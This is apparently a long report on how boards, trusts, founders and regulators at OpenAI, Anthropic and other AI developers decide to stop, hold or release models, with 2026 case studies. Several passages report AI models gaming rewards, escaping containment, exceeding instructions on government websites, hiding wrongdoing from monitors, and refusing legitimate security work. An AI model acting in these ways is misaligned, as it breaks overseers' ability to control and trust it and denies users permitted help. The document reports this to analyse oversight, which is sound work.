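In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the range of records that stockholders can inspect before they sue. They can still normally get the board's minutes, records of its actions and the materials that directors received in connection with those actions, but not emails. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce an equivalent. To get anything else, stockholders must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the record is necessary and essential.

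Under these rules, Boeing's stockholders would probably still have obtained the minutes and board papers, but few of the emails. The change gives companies a good reason to keep formal minutes, because minutes help to keep emails private. It may also tempt cautious executives to present bad news to the board "for information", because a paper on which the board takes no action is arguably outside the records that stockholders can demand. If a suit survives a motion to dismiss, however, stockholders can still seek emails through the court.

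Companies therefore have reasons both to write full minutes and to write bland ones. Bafus and colleagues say that deciding what to leave out of minutes takes experienced human judgment, and warn that directors may censor themselves if an AI tool transcribes everything they say. This is a good argument against transcripts, but not against recording reasons. Minutes that read only "The board discussed safety and approved the release" would give a claimant little to quote, but they would not help the directors prove that they had considered the nine bad runs, and their successors could not learn from them.

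One paragraph could record the rate of unauthorised actions and its range, the testers' request for a delay, the alternatives the board considered, and the board's reasons and conditions. It would need to attribute remarks only to directors who wanted their dissent recorded. Legal advice could go in a separate, confidential document.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to write this record before they act. They argue that a record written afterwards can show that people heard an objection, but not that the objection could have changed the decision. They would judge directors on how they handled the evidence and warnings, not on how the release turned out. Otherwise directors might avoid risky decisions, much as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

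Boards commonly approve the minutes of one meeting at the next, which may be weeks after the model's release. If the model has caused harm by then, directors will be tempted to make their earlier doubts sound stronger or weaker than they were. The board can avoid this by agreeing on the wording of the reasons for its decision and any conditions before the first meeting ends.

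## Who votes, who can veto and who can replace the directors

The directors' vote on whether to continue with a model is not always final. At OpenAI, a committee of the non-profit that controls the company can block a release that the company's own board has approved. At Anthropic, a small group of trustees can replace most of the directors, and at Meta a single stockholder can replace all of them. These powers matter most when a chief executive and a board agree to continue but someone who holds one of these powers disagrees.

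### OpenAI's Foundation and its committee

The OpenAI Foundation has no stockholders, and its directors choose their own successors. It holds a special class of the company's stock that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company's directors appoint the chief executive, so the Foundation could change the company's management by first replacing those directors.

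OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have stopped the non-profit from overseeing the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The company changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, and both states attached conditions to the revised plan. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI contains the fullest list of these conditions.

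OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over a model. Under the memorandum, it can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. It could block a release without the company's board agreeing, even if the chief executive had decided that the model's safeguards satisfied the *Preparedness Framework*.

The memorandum describes this power in one clause as "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and in another as authority to halt a release. If the committee's four members split evenly, no motion would pass under Delaware's default voting rule, so a release would stop if it needed the committee's approval but go ahead if the committee had to vote to halt it. Which would happen depends on a contract between the Foundation and the company that OpenAI had to give to California's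 attorney general.

The committee's power over training is less certain. It oversees safety practices in development and deployment, but the strongest measure the memorandum mentions is halting a release. The committee could argue that a training run like the one OpenAI paused in August 2026 is a safety matter and needs its approval. If the company disagreed, the Foundation's board could settle the dispute by replacing the company's directors.

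### When OpenAI's directors may not weigh profit

OpenAI's charter requires the company's directors to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. According to the memorandum, the directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" on these issues. Directors of other public benefit corporations, by contrast, balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests.

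In the earlier invented example of a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, OpenAI's directors could not count the $4 billion profit as a gain to stockholders. Read literally, the rule would also bar them from counting the company's expected liability of $1 billion, because damages are a loss to stockholders. They would have to compare the $20 billion benefit to society with the full expected harm of $50 billion, so they would not release the model untested.

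A director could still treat profit as a means to the mission, arguing that OpenAI needs the revenue to pay for safety research or that a delay would give the lead to a less careful rival. The rule does not clearly forbid this argument, since the director would be considering the mission. But the director would at least have to explain how the money helps humanity, which is harder than showing that it helps stockholders.

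The memorandum does not define "safety and security issue" or name anyone to decide what counts as one. An ability to break into computers obviously qualifies. A change that makes a chatbot more agreeable is harder to classify, as is a choice between using scarce computing capacity for customers and for tests. Executives usually prepare the board's papers, so they will often classify an issue first. If they present the chatbot's personality as a product decision, directors may weigh profit again.

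The committee's chair observes the company's board meetings and so is well placed to object. The chair may also attend meetings of the board's committees, and must receive all the information that the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about AI safety. Stockholders have little reason to sue over a rule that requires directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests, so the attorneys general are most likely to enforce it. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. Disputes under California's memorandum go to a San Francisco court.

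Neither state can order OpenAI to stop a model simply by invoking these conditions. California gets at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to change the company's mission, hand over control of the company or give up its right to appoint directors. California could use that time to object or sue, but the memorandum does not require the state's consent. California and OpenAI could also agree to loosen the terms. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for looser terms because its structure was making it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price.

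### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation can check the company only if its directors are willing to disagree with the company's directors, but most of the Foundation's directors serve on both boards. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter found in 2026 that the Foundation had put all but one of its directors on the company's board. The exception was the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, whom the states' conditions bar from that board.

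If the committee still had four members, the three members besides Kolter also sat on the company's board. They could approve a release as company directors and then review it as committee members. They would know the case well, but halting a release they had just voted for would be awkward, and Kolter could not pass a motion to halt it alone.

OpenAI promised the states that within a year of the October 2025 restructuring, at least one more director besides Kolter would serve only on the Foundation's board. It had not done this when Fried and Reiter wrote, and it is unclear whether it met the late October 2026 deadline. Keeping the promise would give Kolter an ally who also has no seat on the company's board, though the other Foundation directors could still outvote them both.

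Directors who sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's must take annual training on their duties to each, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The Foundation received a stake of about 26 per cent in the company in the restructuring, so a long hold on a system could reduce the money the Foundation has for charity. The charter tells directors not to count that loss when they decide on safety.

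### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has one Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The company's founders have one Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share carries any right to profits. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the two powers together as if they were percentages of the same vote.

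The Trust can lose its board majority by leaving a seat empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board on October 7, shortly before the company filed to go public. The Trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four had been vacant since a director resigned in May, so its three directors were only half of the six in office. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so the Trust's directors could not have forced through a hold on a system if he and the other two directors opposed it. The Trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

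The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In October 2026 they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist. A fifth seat was empty. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who designed the Trust and published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, had described the members as experts in AI and ethics. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust now looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The criticism is fair, although trustees who mostly choose directors may need to judge people well more than they need to understand a hacking test.

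Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the empty seat belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who left in August to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar's work as a trustee. But trustees who might want to work for the company have a reason to avoid quarrelling with its managers, even if they own none of its stock. A waiting period of a few years between the two roles would reduce this problem.

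The Trust has no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy. It mostly influences decisions about a model by choosing directors and giving advice. But Anthropic's safety policy requires the Trust's approval when the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with rivals, so the trustees could then block a model themselves. Both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, are directors whom the Trust appears to have chosen.

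Seven founders own the company that holds the Class F share, and a majority of them decides how to vote that share. Any four can therefore control its vote, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Each founder owns about 240 million Anthropic shares, roughly 1.4 per cent of the stock. This means that four founders who together own less than 6 per cent can outvote everybody else on most matters.

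If the founders cannot reach a majority, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share ceases to exist once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. In any one year, stockholders could normally replace only about a third of the directors they elect.

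The founders' votes do not depend on how much stock they keep. They have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stock. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the share offering, this would reduce each founder's stake from about $21 billion to about $4 billion. A founder would then lose much less from a long hold, though $4 billion is still a lot to have in one company.

### Who can overrule the Trust

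The Trust's Class T share has no expiry date, but the Trust can still lose its power. Delaware law generally gives the holder of a special class of stock a separate vote on charter changes that would harm its rights, so the founders cannot use their 50.1 per cent to abolish the share in an ordinary vote. Overruling the trustees requires a special procedure.

Before the share offering, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could end the Trust and remove the directors it had chosen. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch", and Anthropic calls it a failsafe. loops found no procedure for using it in the company's charter and concluded that the procedure must be in the Trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published. The agreement became public in October as an exhibit to the prospectus, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's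 $42bn chip notes*.

Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which lets them vote on a few matters but gives them no share of the profits. They lose the stock if they join a competitor.

The kill switch used to protect investors from trustees who cared too little about money. If Mowshowitz is right, people inside the company can now use it, and outside investors can no longer use it without them. The trustees could still remove directors who backed a reckless chief executive if most of the founders or enough of the staff also had doubts, but they could not hold out against a chief executive who had the support of both groups.

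Anthropic's directors would have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if the Trust lost its share. KSL reports that the same would be true if somebody with no commitment to the mission acquired the share. But directors chosen by a new owner could balance the various interests very differently.

### Where a founder can outvote everyone

Founders of other technology companies usually keep control through shares with extra votes. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs only about 9 per cent of the stock to have half the votes.

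Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can elect or remove every director alone. In 2025 he held about 61 per cent of the votes with less than 15 per cent of the stock. Elon Musk is in a similar position at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Before the two companies merged in February 2026, Musk had about 79 per cent of SpaceX's votes and about 42 per cent of its stock. The merger and later share sales may have changed these figures.

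At Alphabet, Google's parent company, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes, but neither has a majority. They could replace a board that refused to release a model only if they agreed to do so. Microsoft has no controlling stockholder. Each share carries one vote, and the largest holders are investment firms that each own less than a tenth of the company.

Zuckerberg and Musk are also the chief executives of their companies, which removes most of the board's power over management. A board can legally order a chief executive to hold back a model and can dismiss one who refuses, but a chief executive with most of the votes can replace those directors. Independent directors at Meta or SpaceX can still ask questions, record objections or resign in public, but they cannot stop a release for long if the founder is determined to proceed.

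The same arrangement would protect a founder who wanted to stop. Zuckerberg could hold back a model for a year despite investors' complaints, whereas Microsoft's chief executive would have to keep the confidence of a board that investors can replace. Founder control therefore makes the decision depend on one person's judgment, which could favour caution or speed.

Investors seem willing to accept founder control. According to Lichtenberg, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that since 1980 such companies had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while technology companies with one class had trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founder control improves performance, because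 the most promising companies can most easily persuade investors to give up their votes.

### What each body can do alone

The table shows what each body can do without anyone else's agreement. It treats founders as stockholders and leaves out the orders they can give as executives.

| Body | Stop a training run | Stop a release | Replace directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI company's board | Yes | Yes | No |
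| Safety and Security Committee | Unclear | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | By replacing the company's directors | Through its committee | All of the company's directors |
| Anthropic's board | Yes | Yes | No |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only if the safety policy requires its approval | Only if the safety policy requires its approval | A majority |
| Anthropic's founders | No | No | The rest |
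| Meta's controlling stockholder | No | No | All |
| Attorneys general | Only through a court | Only through a court | No |

Replacing directors is a slow way to stop a model. The Trust would have to learn of the danger, agree that the board was wrong, remove some directors and find others willing to serve. The new directors would then have to meet and vote. This might stop a training run that lasted for months, but it would probably take too long to stop a release planned for the following week.

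The threat of removal can influence directors sooner than removal itself. Directors who know that the trustees are worried may delay a release to avoid a confrontation. But the trustees have to hear about the release early enough to object, and the threat has to be credible. A director who expects the founders and staff to overrule the Trust has less reason to delay.

### Guardians who do too much

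Fried and Reiter use the word "guardians" for people who can override a company's investors to protect its mission and who choose their own successors. Critics usually worry that guardians will be too weak, but Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much and harm both the investors and the mission.

They reason that success at a mission is hard to measure. A company can pay managers more when profits rise, but nobody can calculate how much a director has benefited humanity. Guardians therefore have no financial incentive to pursue the mission well, and investors cannot dismiss them if they do not. Sincere but mistaken guardians could do great damage before anyone stopped them.

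Fried and Reiter's main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who could overrule it to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. In July 2021 these directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever investments, and the directors' decision cost Unilever's investors billions of dollars in market value. It also led to permanent sales of the ice cream the directors had wanted to stop selling, because in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to continue indefinitely.

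The other example is the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023, which it soon reversed. Fried and Reiter argue that the dismissal nearly wiped out investors and may have left the company less safe, because some of its most safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors.

Two cases are not much evidence, and in both the guardians had too little power. Unilever found a way round the directors of Ben & Jerry's, and OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave. Perhaps the guardians would have achieved their aims if nobody could have bypassed them. Fried and Reiter could reply that guardians ought to foresee such reactions, since a decision that others will immediately undo does not help the mission. That is a good argument against dramatic gestures, but a weaker one against holding a model back for a month, which staff and investors can tolerate much more easily.

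Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the Ben & Jerry's directors had worked with Unilever for about two decades without a public crisis. They do not claim that guardians always fail, and they say they do not know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians. Fried discloses having been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's kill switch makes such a crisis less likely, because trustees will be more careful if investors can dismiss them. They wrote before the share offering, when investors still held the switch. They also accept that trustees who fear dismissal may fail to act when they should.

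### Guardians who do too little

The more common criticism is that guardians gradually give way to commercial pressure. A 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, which Fried and Reiter summarise, calls this "amoral drift" and concludes that it may be inevitable. It describes employees paid in stock as "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than the social mission. Other scholars Fried and Reiter cite point to investors who can withhold the next round of funding, business partners with their own interests, and founders the company cannot do without.

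In this account, guardians can give way without being greedy or dishonest. Each time a model is ready, holding it back has an obvious downside and an uncertain benefit, and everyone the guardians meet has a reason to continue. The guardians may allow one exception and then find it harder to refuse the next. OpenAI's plan to remove the non-profit's oversight is good evidence that a company under such pressure will try to weaken its guardians.

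The outcome of OpenAI's restructuring plan is evidence that a non-profit doesn't inevitably lose control of an AI company, because two attorneys general had the legal power to insist that OpenAI's non-profit keep it. But OpenAI, unusually, began as a charity. No attorney general has comparable power over a developer that began as an ordinary business, and Anthropic's Trust exists only because Anthropic chose to create it.

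Anthropic's defenders could argue that its founders can ignore investors who want faster releases because they hold 50.1 per cent of the general vote. The company's refusal to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose suggests that it will sometimes give up sales. But the founders' majority protects the mission only from outside investors. Founders and employees with stock are also on the list of people who cause drift, and on Mowshowitz's reading they are the ones who can overrule the Trust.

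A committee that approves every model for years gets no practice in stopping one, and executives come to treat its approval as a formality. When it finally objects, the company is unprepared, and the objection looks like an attack on management. If the committee regularly imposed small conditions, such as another week of testing, it would learn how executives and staff respond before it had to halt an important release.

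Guardians at one company may also achieve little if its rivals have none. Fried and Reiter expect unguarded companies to rush into any profitable business that a guarded one gives up, and they warn regulators not to rely on companies to install guardians voluntarily. Like other arguments about rivals, this one is weak when the danger comes from the company's own training or testing. But a committee could prevent that damage only if its powers covered more than releases.

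## Decisions to stop, hold or continue that are on the public record

OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in November 2023, the clearest example so far of a frontier developer's board directly using its final authority. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted, paused or delayed several models, but neither company mentioned a board vote when announcing those decisions.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

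On November 17, 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. Four of its six members made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, took no part. The four announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", according to Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025). They did not give an example or mention a specific model.

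Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that Altman had told the directors that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for evidence and found that the panel had approved only one. According to Hagey, the outside directors also learned from an employee that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. If these accounts are right, the directors could not rely on what they were told about whether a model had passed its safety review, and they discovered this only because Toner asked for evidence and an employee spoke up.

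Sutskever gave more evidence in an October 2025 deposition for *Musk v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused the company of betraying its charitable purpose. He testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He had kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge was, and he called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

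*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former directors testified that Altman had misled them. A federal jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026, but his claims concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled the board.

The dismissal lasted five days. By November 18, investors and employees were pressing the directors to reverse it. On November 20, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research lab at the company. According to Fan and Nguyen, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened in a letter to follow Altman and Brockman unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. Sutskever also signed the letter. Many employees had money at stake as well, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.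 On November 22, Altman returned as chief executive under a new board, which kept only D'Angelo from the four directors who had dismissed him.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but no way to keep the staff. They had also given employees almost no reason to accept losing a popular leader and a large payment. A fuller explanation might not have saved the decision, but employees would have had to judge the evidence as well as the board's competence.

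The directors were probably not deciding whether a particular system was too dangerous to continue. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board and, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, found that it arose from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Gioino writes that the directors reportedly acted partly over safety. Both accounts could be true, since directors who don't believe their chief executive cannot judge the safety of anything that executive reports on. OpenAI did not publish the full investigation, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale separated distrust from safety concerns.

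### Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to put its Claude Mythos Preview model on general sale because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave roughly 50 organisations, including large technology companies and maintainers of widely used software, access to the model and promised them up to $100 million in free use, so that they could repair flaws before others had similar models.

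Anthropic wrote that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had not required the restriction, so the company was holding back a product by choice, two months after it had given up its general promise to pause. The policy would not normally require a board vote, and Anthropic did not announce one or publish an estimate of the lost sales. Free use of the model cost the company money, but it also introduced the model to customers who could later pay a great deal for it.

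Anthropic had already discarded three days of the model's reinforcement learning after staff saw signs in February that the model was learning to win rewards without doing the assigned tasks. They changed the training tasks and resumed from an earlier version, as *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes. Even if the run had used all of Anthropic's research computing, the three days would have cost only about $160 million. A company can make such a decision in an afternoon, and most boards would not expect to hear of it beforehand.

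Anthropic ended the limited release in stages. In June, it released Fable 5, which had safeguards against misuse, to the public and kept Mythos 5, which lacked the cyber safeguards, for selected partners. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company was "deliberately more conservative" with the June release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

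### The suspension that Anthropic did not choose

The US government stopped both models within days. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, Arab News reported in *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026).

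Global Government Forum reported in *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) that the US government feared intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models and use them for cyberattacks. The government did not publish the order. According to Anthropic, whose account Just Security summarises in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, officials were worried about reported ways of getting round the models' safety controls.

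Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, American or foreign, and left its other models running. It said this was the only way to be sure of complying. According to LBC, it also called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a statutory process, Defensemirror.com reported in *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

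The directors had almost no choice but to obey the order, because wilfully breaching American export controls is a crime for which individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years. They could have considered a legal challenge, or asked whether the company could keep serving Americans by checking customers' nationality. Anthropic has not said whether they discussed either option.

The lost revenue depends on how long the suspension lasted and how many customers used an older model instead. Anthropic's revenue in that quarter was more than $11.5 billion, or about $126 million a day. If the two new models had brought in an extra tenth of that, each day without them would have cost Anthropic about $13 million. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 in July, so the government had presumably lifted or loosened the order by then. By the end of August, customers were using Fable 5 again.

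A board that approves a release should therefore consider that a government may reverse it. Anthropic had to withdraw the models so suddenly that customers had no time to move their work. A developer can reduce this harm by keeping an older model available and promising customers less about continuous access to the newest one.

### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

OpenAI stopped and restarted different kinds of work at different times, which makes "the August pause" a slightly misleading name.

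| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | After the Hugging Face incident, stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet |
| Some time before August 18 | Stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| August 7 | Announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level; stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
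| August 18 | Disclosed the two-week pause; kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| September 25 | Announced a second pause in training its latest models |
| October 1 | Resumed training |

OpenAI has given slightly different accounts of what triggered the two-week pause. On August 18, it cited both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. In September, it described the pause as following the incident. TechSpot complained that OpenAI had not said when the pause began, but Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates it to July. If so, the pause began before OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra, which makes the incident the likelier trigger.

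OpenAI staff had been testing Astra for several days when the company concluded, on the evening of August 6, that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. It based this conclusion on assessments by staff and outside experts, and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that did not meet its new security rules. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the model's release, and a White House official told Axios that the delay was voluntary.

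Much of OpenAI's work continued during the pause, including ChatGPT service for customers and smaller training runs and tests. When the company moved work into more secure computing environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment research, so the pause did not delay the research that might justify ending it.

#### What the pause cost

OpenAI did not publish a total cost. Fortune reported that experts estimated the company had spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face incident. That estimate excludes idle capacity and delayed sales. An OpenAI spokesperson said the release of Astra had been delayed by some weeks.

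That delay probably cost OpenAI little in sales. Its revenue rose 18 per cent in the second quarter to $6.7 billion, or about $74 million a day, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a story for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If Astra raised revenue by a tenth, a three-week delay would put off about $155 million of sales. OpenAI's operating loss that quarter was $12.3 billion, so the delay would have added little to it.

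OpenAI had other reasons to hurry. Liu reports that investors were disappointed that it was growing much more slowly than Anthropic, and that its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion in the previous quarter. Altman said OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon, but the pause would affect later ones. Those delays could cost more than Astra's, but nobody outside the company can estimate their cost yet.

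The new monitoring is a continuing expense. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems that examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimated that this takes about 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. It first applied the monitoring to reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After August 7, it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. A company that accepts this rule will pay for monitoring in every later run, even after a pause ends, so directors should include it in the budget for the next model rather than in the cost of one incident.

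#### What ended the pause

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after isolating risky work from the internet, extending its monitoring and checking how its models behaved in smaller runs. It published some of its evidence on September 1, including Astra's results on the decoy tests.

The evidence supports releasing Astra better than it supports restarting the larger training runs that OpenAI had held back. OpenAI described those runs as training for future versions of Astra. A good result for the current model suggests that the training methods work, but more training could produce a model that behaves differently. Outsiders know which precautions OpenAI took, but it did not publish the score or failure rate that would have kept the runs on hold, so they cannot tell whether the evidence barely or easily met its standard.

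Some people doubted the official reason. Chinese internet users quoted by 刘 suggested that a "safety pause" could become an excuse for a disappointing training run, since outsiders can't easily tell the two apart. That is possible, but it is a weak explanation here because OpenAI released Astra within weeks and the model was far more capable than its predecessor. TechSpot asked how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders on August 10 had influenced the company. The threat cannot explain the restrictions, which OpenAI had announced three days earlier, though it may have affected how long they lasted or how openly the company discussed them.

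Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the pause in public, so executives probably made the main decisions, as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows. The company made its announcement on August 7, the day after it reached its conclusion. If the executives consulted the board before the announcement, the directors had time to meet by phone but hardly time to review the tests carefully.

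### The restricted release of Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to ordinary customers on September 3 with strong safeguards. A small group, including the US government and organisations that protect important infrastructure, had access to its full cyber ability. OpenAI would not name the organisations, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*.

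The restriction delayed sales in cyber defence, which OpenAI regarded as a critical source of revenue and had made a priority for its new chief revenue officer. OpenAI planned to admit more of these customers once it was confident in the safeguards. Strict safeguards could also annoy the customers it did admit, since the system might misclassify repairing a flaw as preparing an attack and stop the work. Hugging Face had run into this problem in July, when Anthropic's models refused to help it respond to the break-in and it turned to a Chinese model instead.

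OpenAI's evidence for the release was mixed. In tests with prompts designed to get round its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. Astra therefore failed to refuse 85 of every 1,000 such requests, although an attacker would still have to get past other safeguards. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

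But Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it was less likely to reveal wrongdoing in its written reasoning, and that it sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when testers told it to. Some of the fall in warnings could therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitors missed. OpenAI had reasons to think this was not the main explanation. Astra also did better in tests that examined its actions directly, and it evaded the monitors mostly when testers asked it to. Directors would still want to know about both results, because the company was relying on monitoring as a second line of defence against a badly behaved model.

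The Safety and Security Committee had the power to stop this release. OpenAI did not announce whether the committee reviewed the evidence, asked for changes or voted. The committee may have required the restriction on cyber work, or the executives may have proposed it themselves.

### A second pause and a withheld model

OpenAI paused frontier model training again about three weeks after the release. On September 20, an agent in training gained limited access to the internet through a configuration error. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took a week to learn of the break-in. The new monitoring evidently helped the company notice an escape much faster, but its containment had failed again.

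On September 25, OpenAI announced that it had stopped training and testing its latest models and running them with tools inside the company. ChatGPT and its paid services for developers continued. Earlier that day, it had disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in future, Condon reports. It abandoned the affected training run and planned to start a new one with more measures to improve the model's behaviour.

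The government's attitude did not require this. President Trump had just told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI may have feared Congress, customers or the courts more than the White House, but it gave the incident as its reason.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1, six days after the announcement. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents attack its defences and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It disclosed the restart only on October 23, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so outsiders had no chance to question the evidence before training resumed.

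On October 22, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. If a board had made the restart conditional on outside confirmation of the repairs, OpenAI's statement would not have met that condition.

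On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers pay partly for persistence, so the trait made the model both more valuable and more dangerous.

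Jain's explanation indicates that researchers raised the objection and a safety executive publicly defended the decision, but not who had the final say. The timing was awkward because OpenAI was holding its annual developer conference the next day and gave up the chance to present a new model there. An earlier Astra was still on sale, so the company lost an improvement rather than its whole product.

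### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic reported on August 31 that it too had paused some work. It did so because it had discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, which it disclosed on July 30, and because of the UK institute's August 4 report on Mythos 5.

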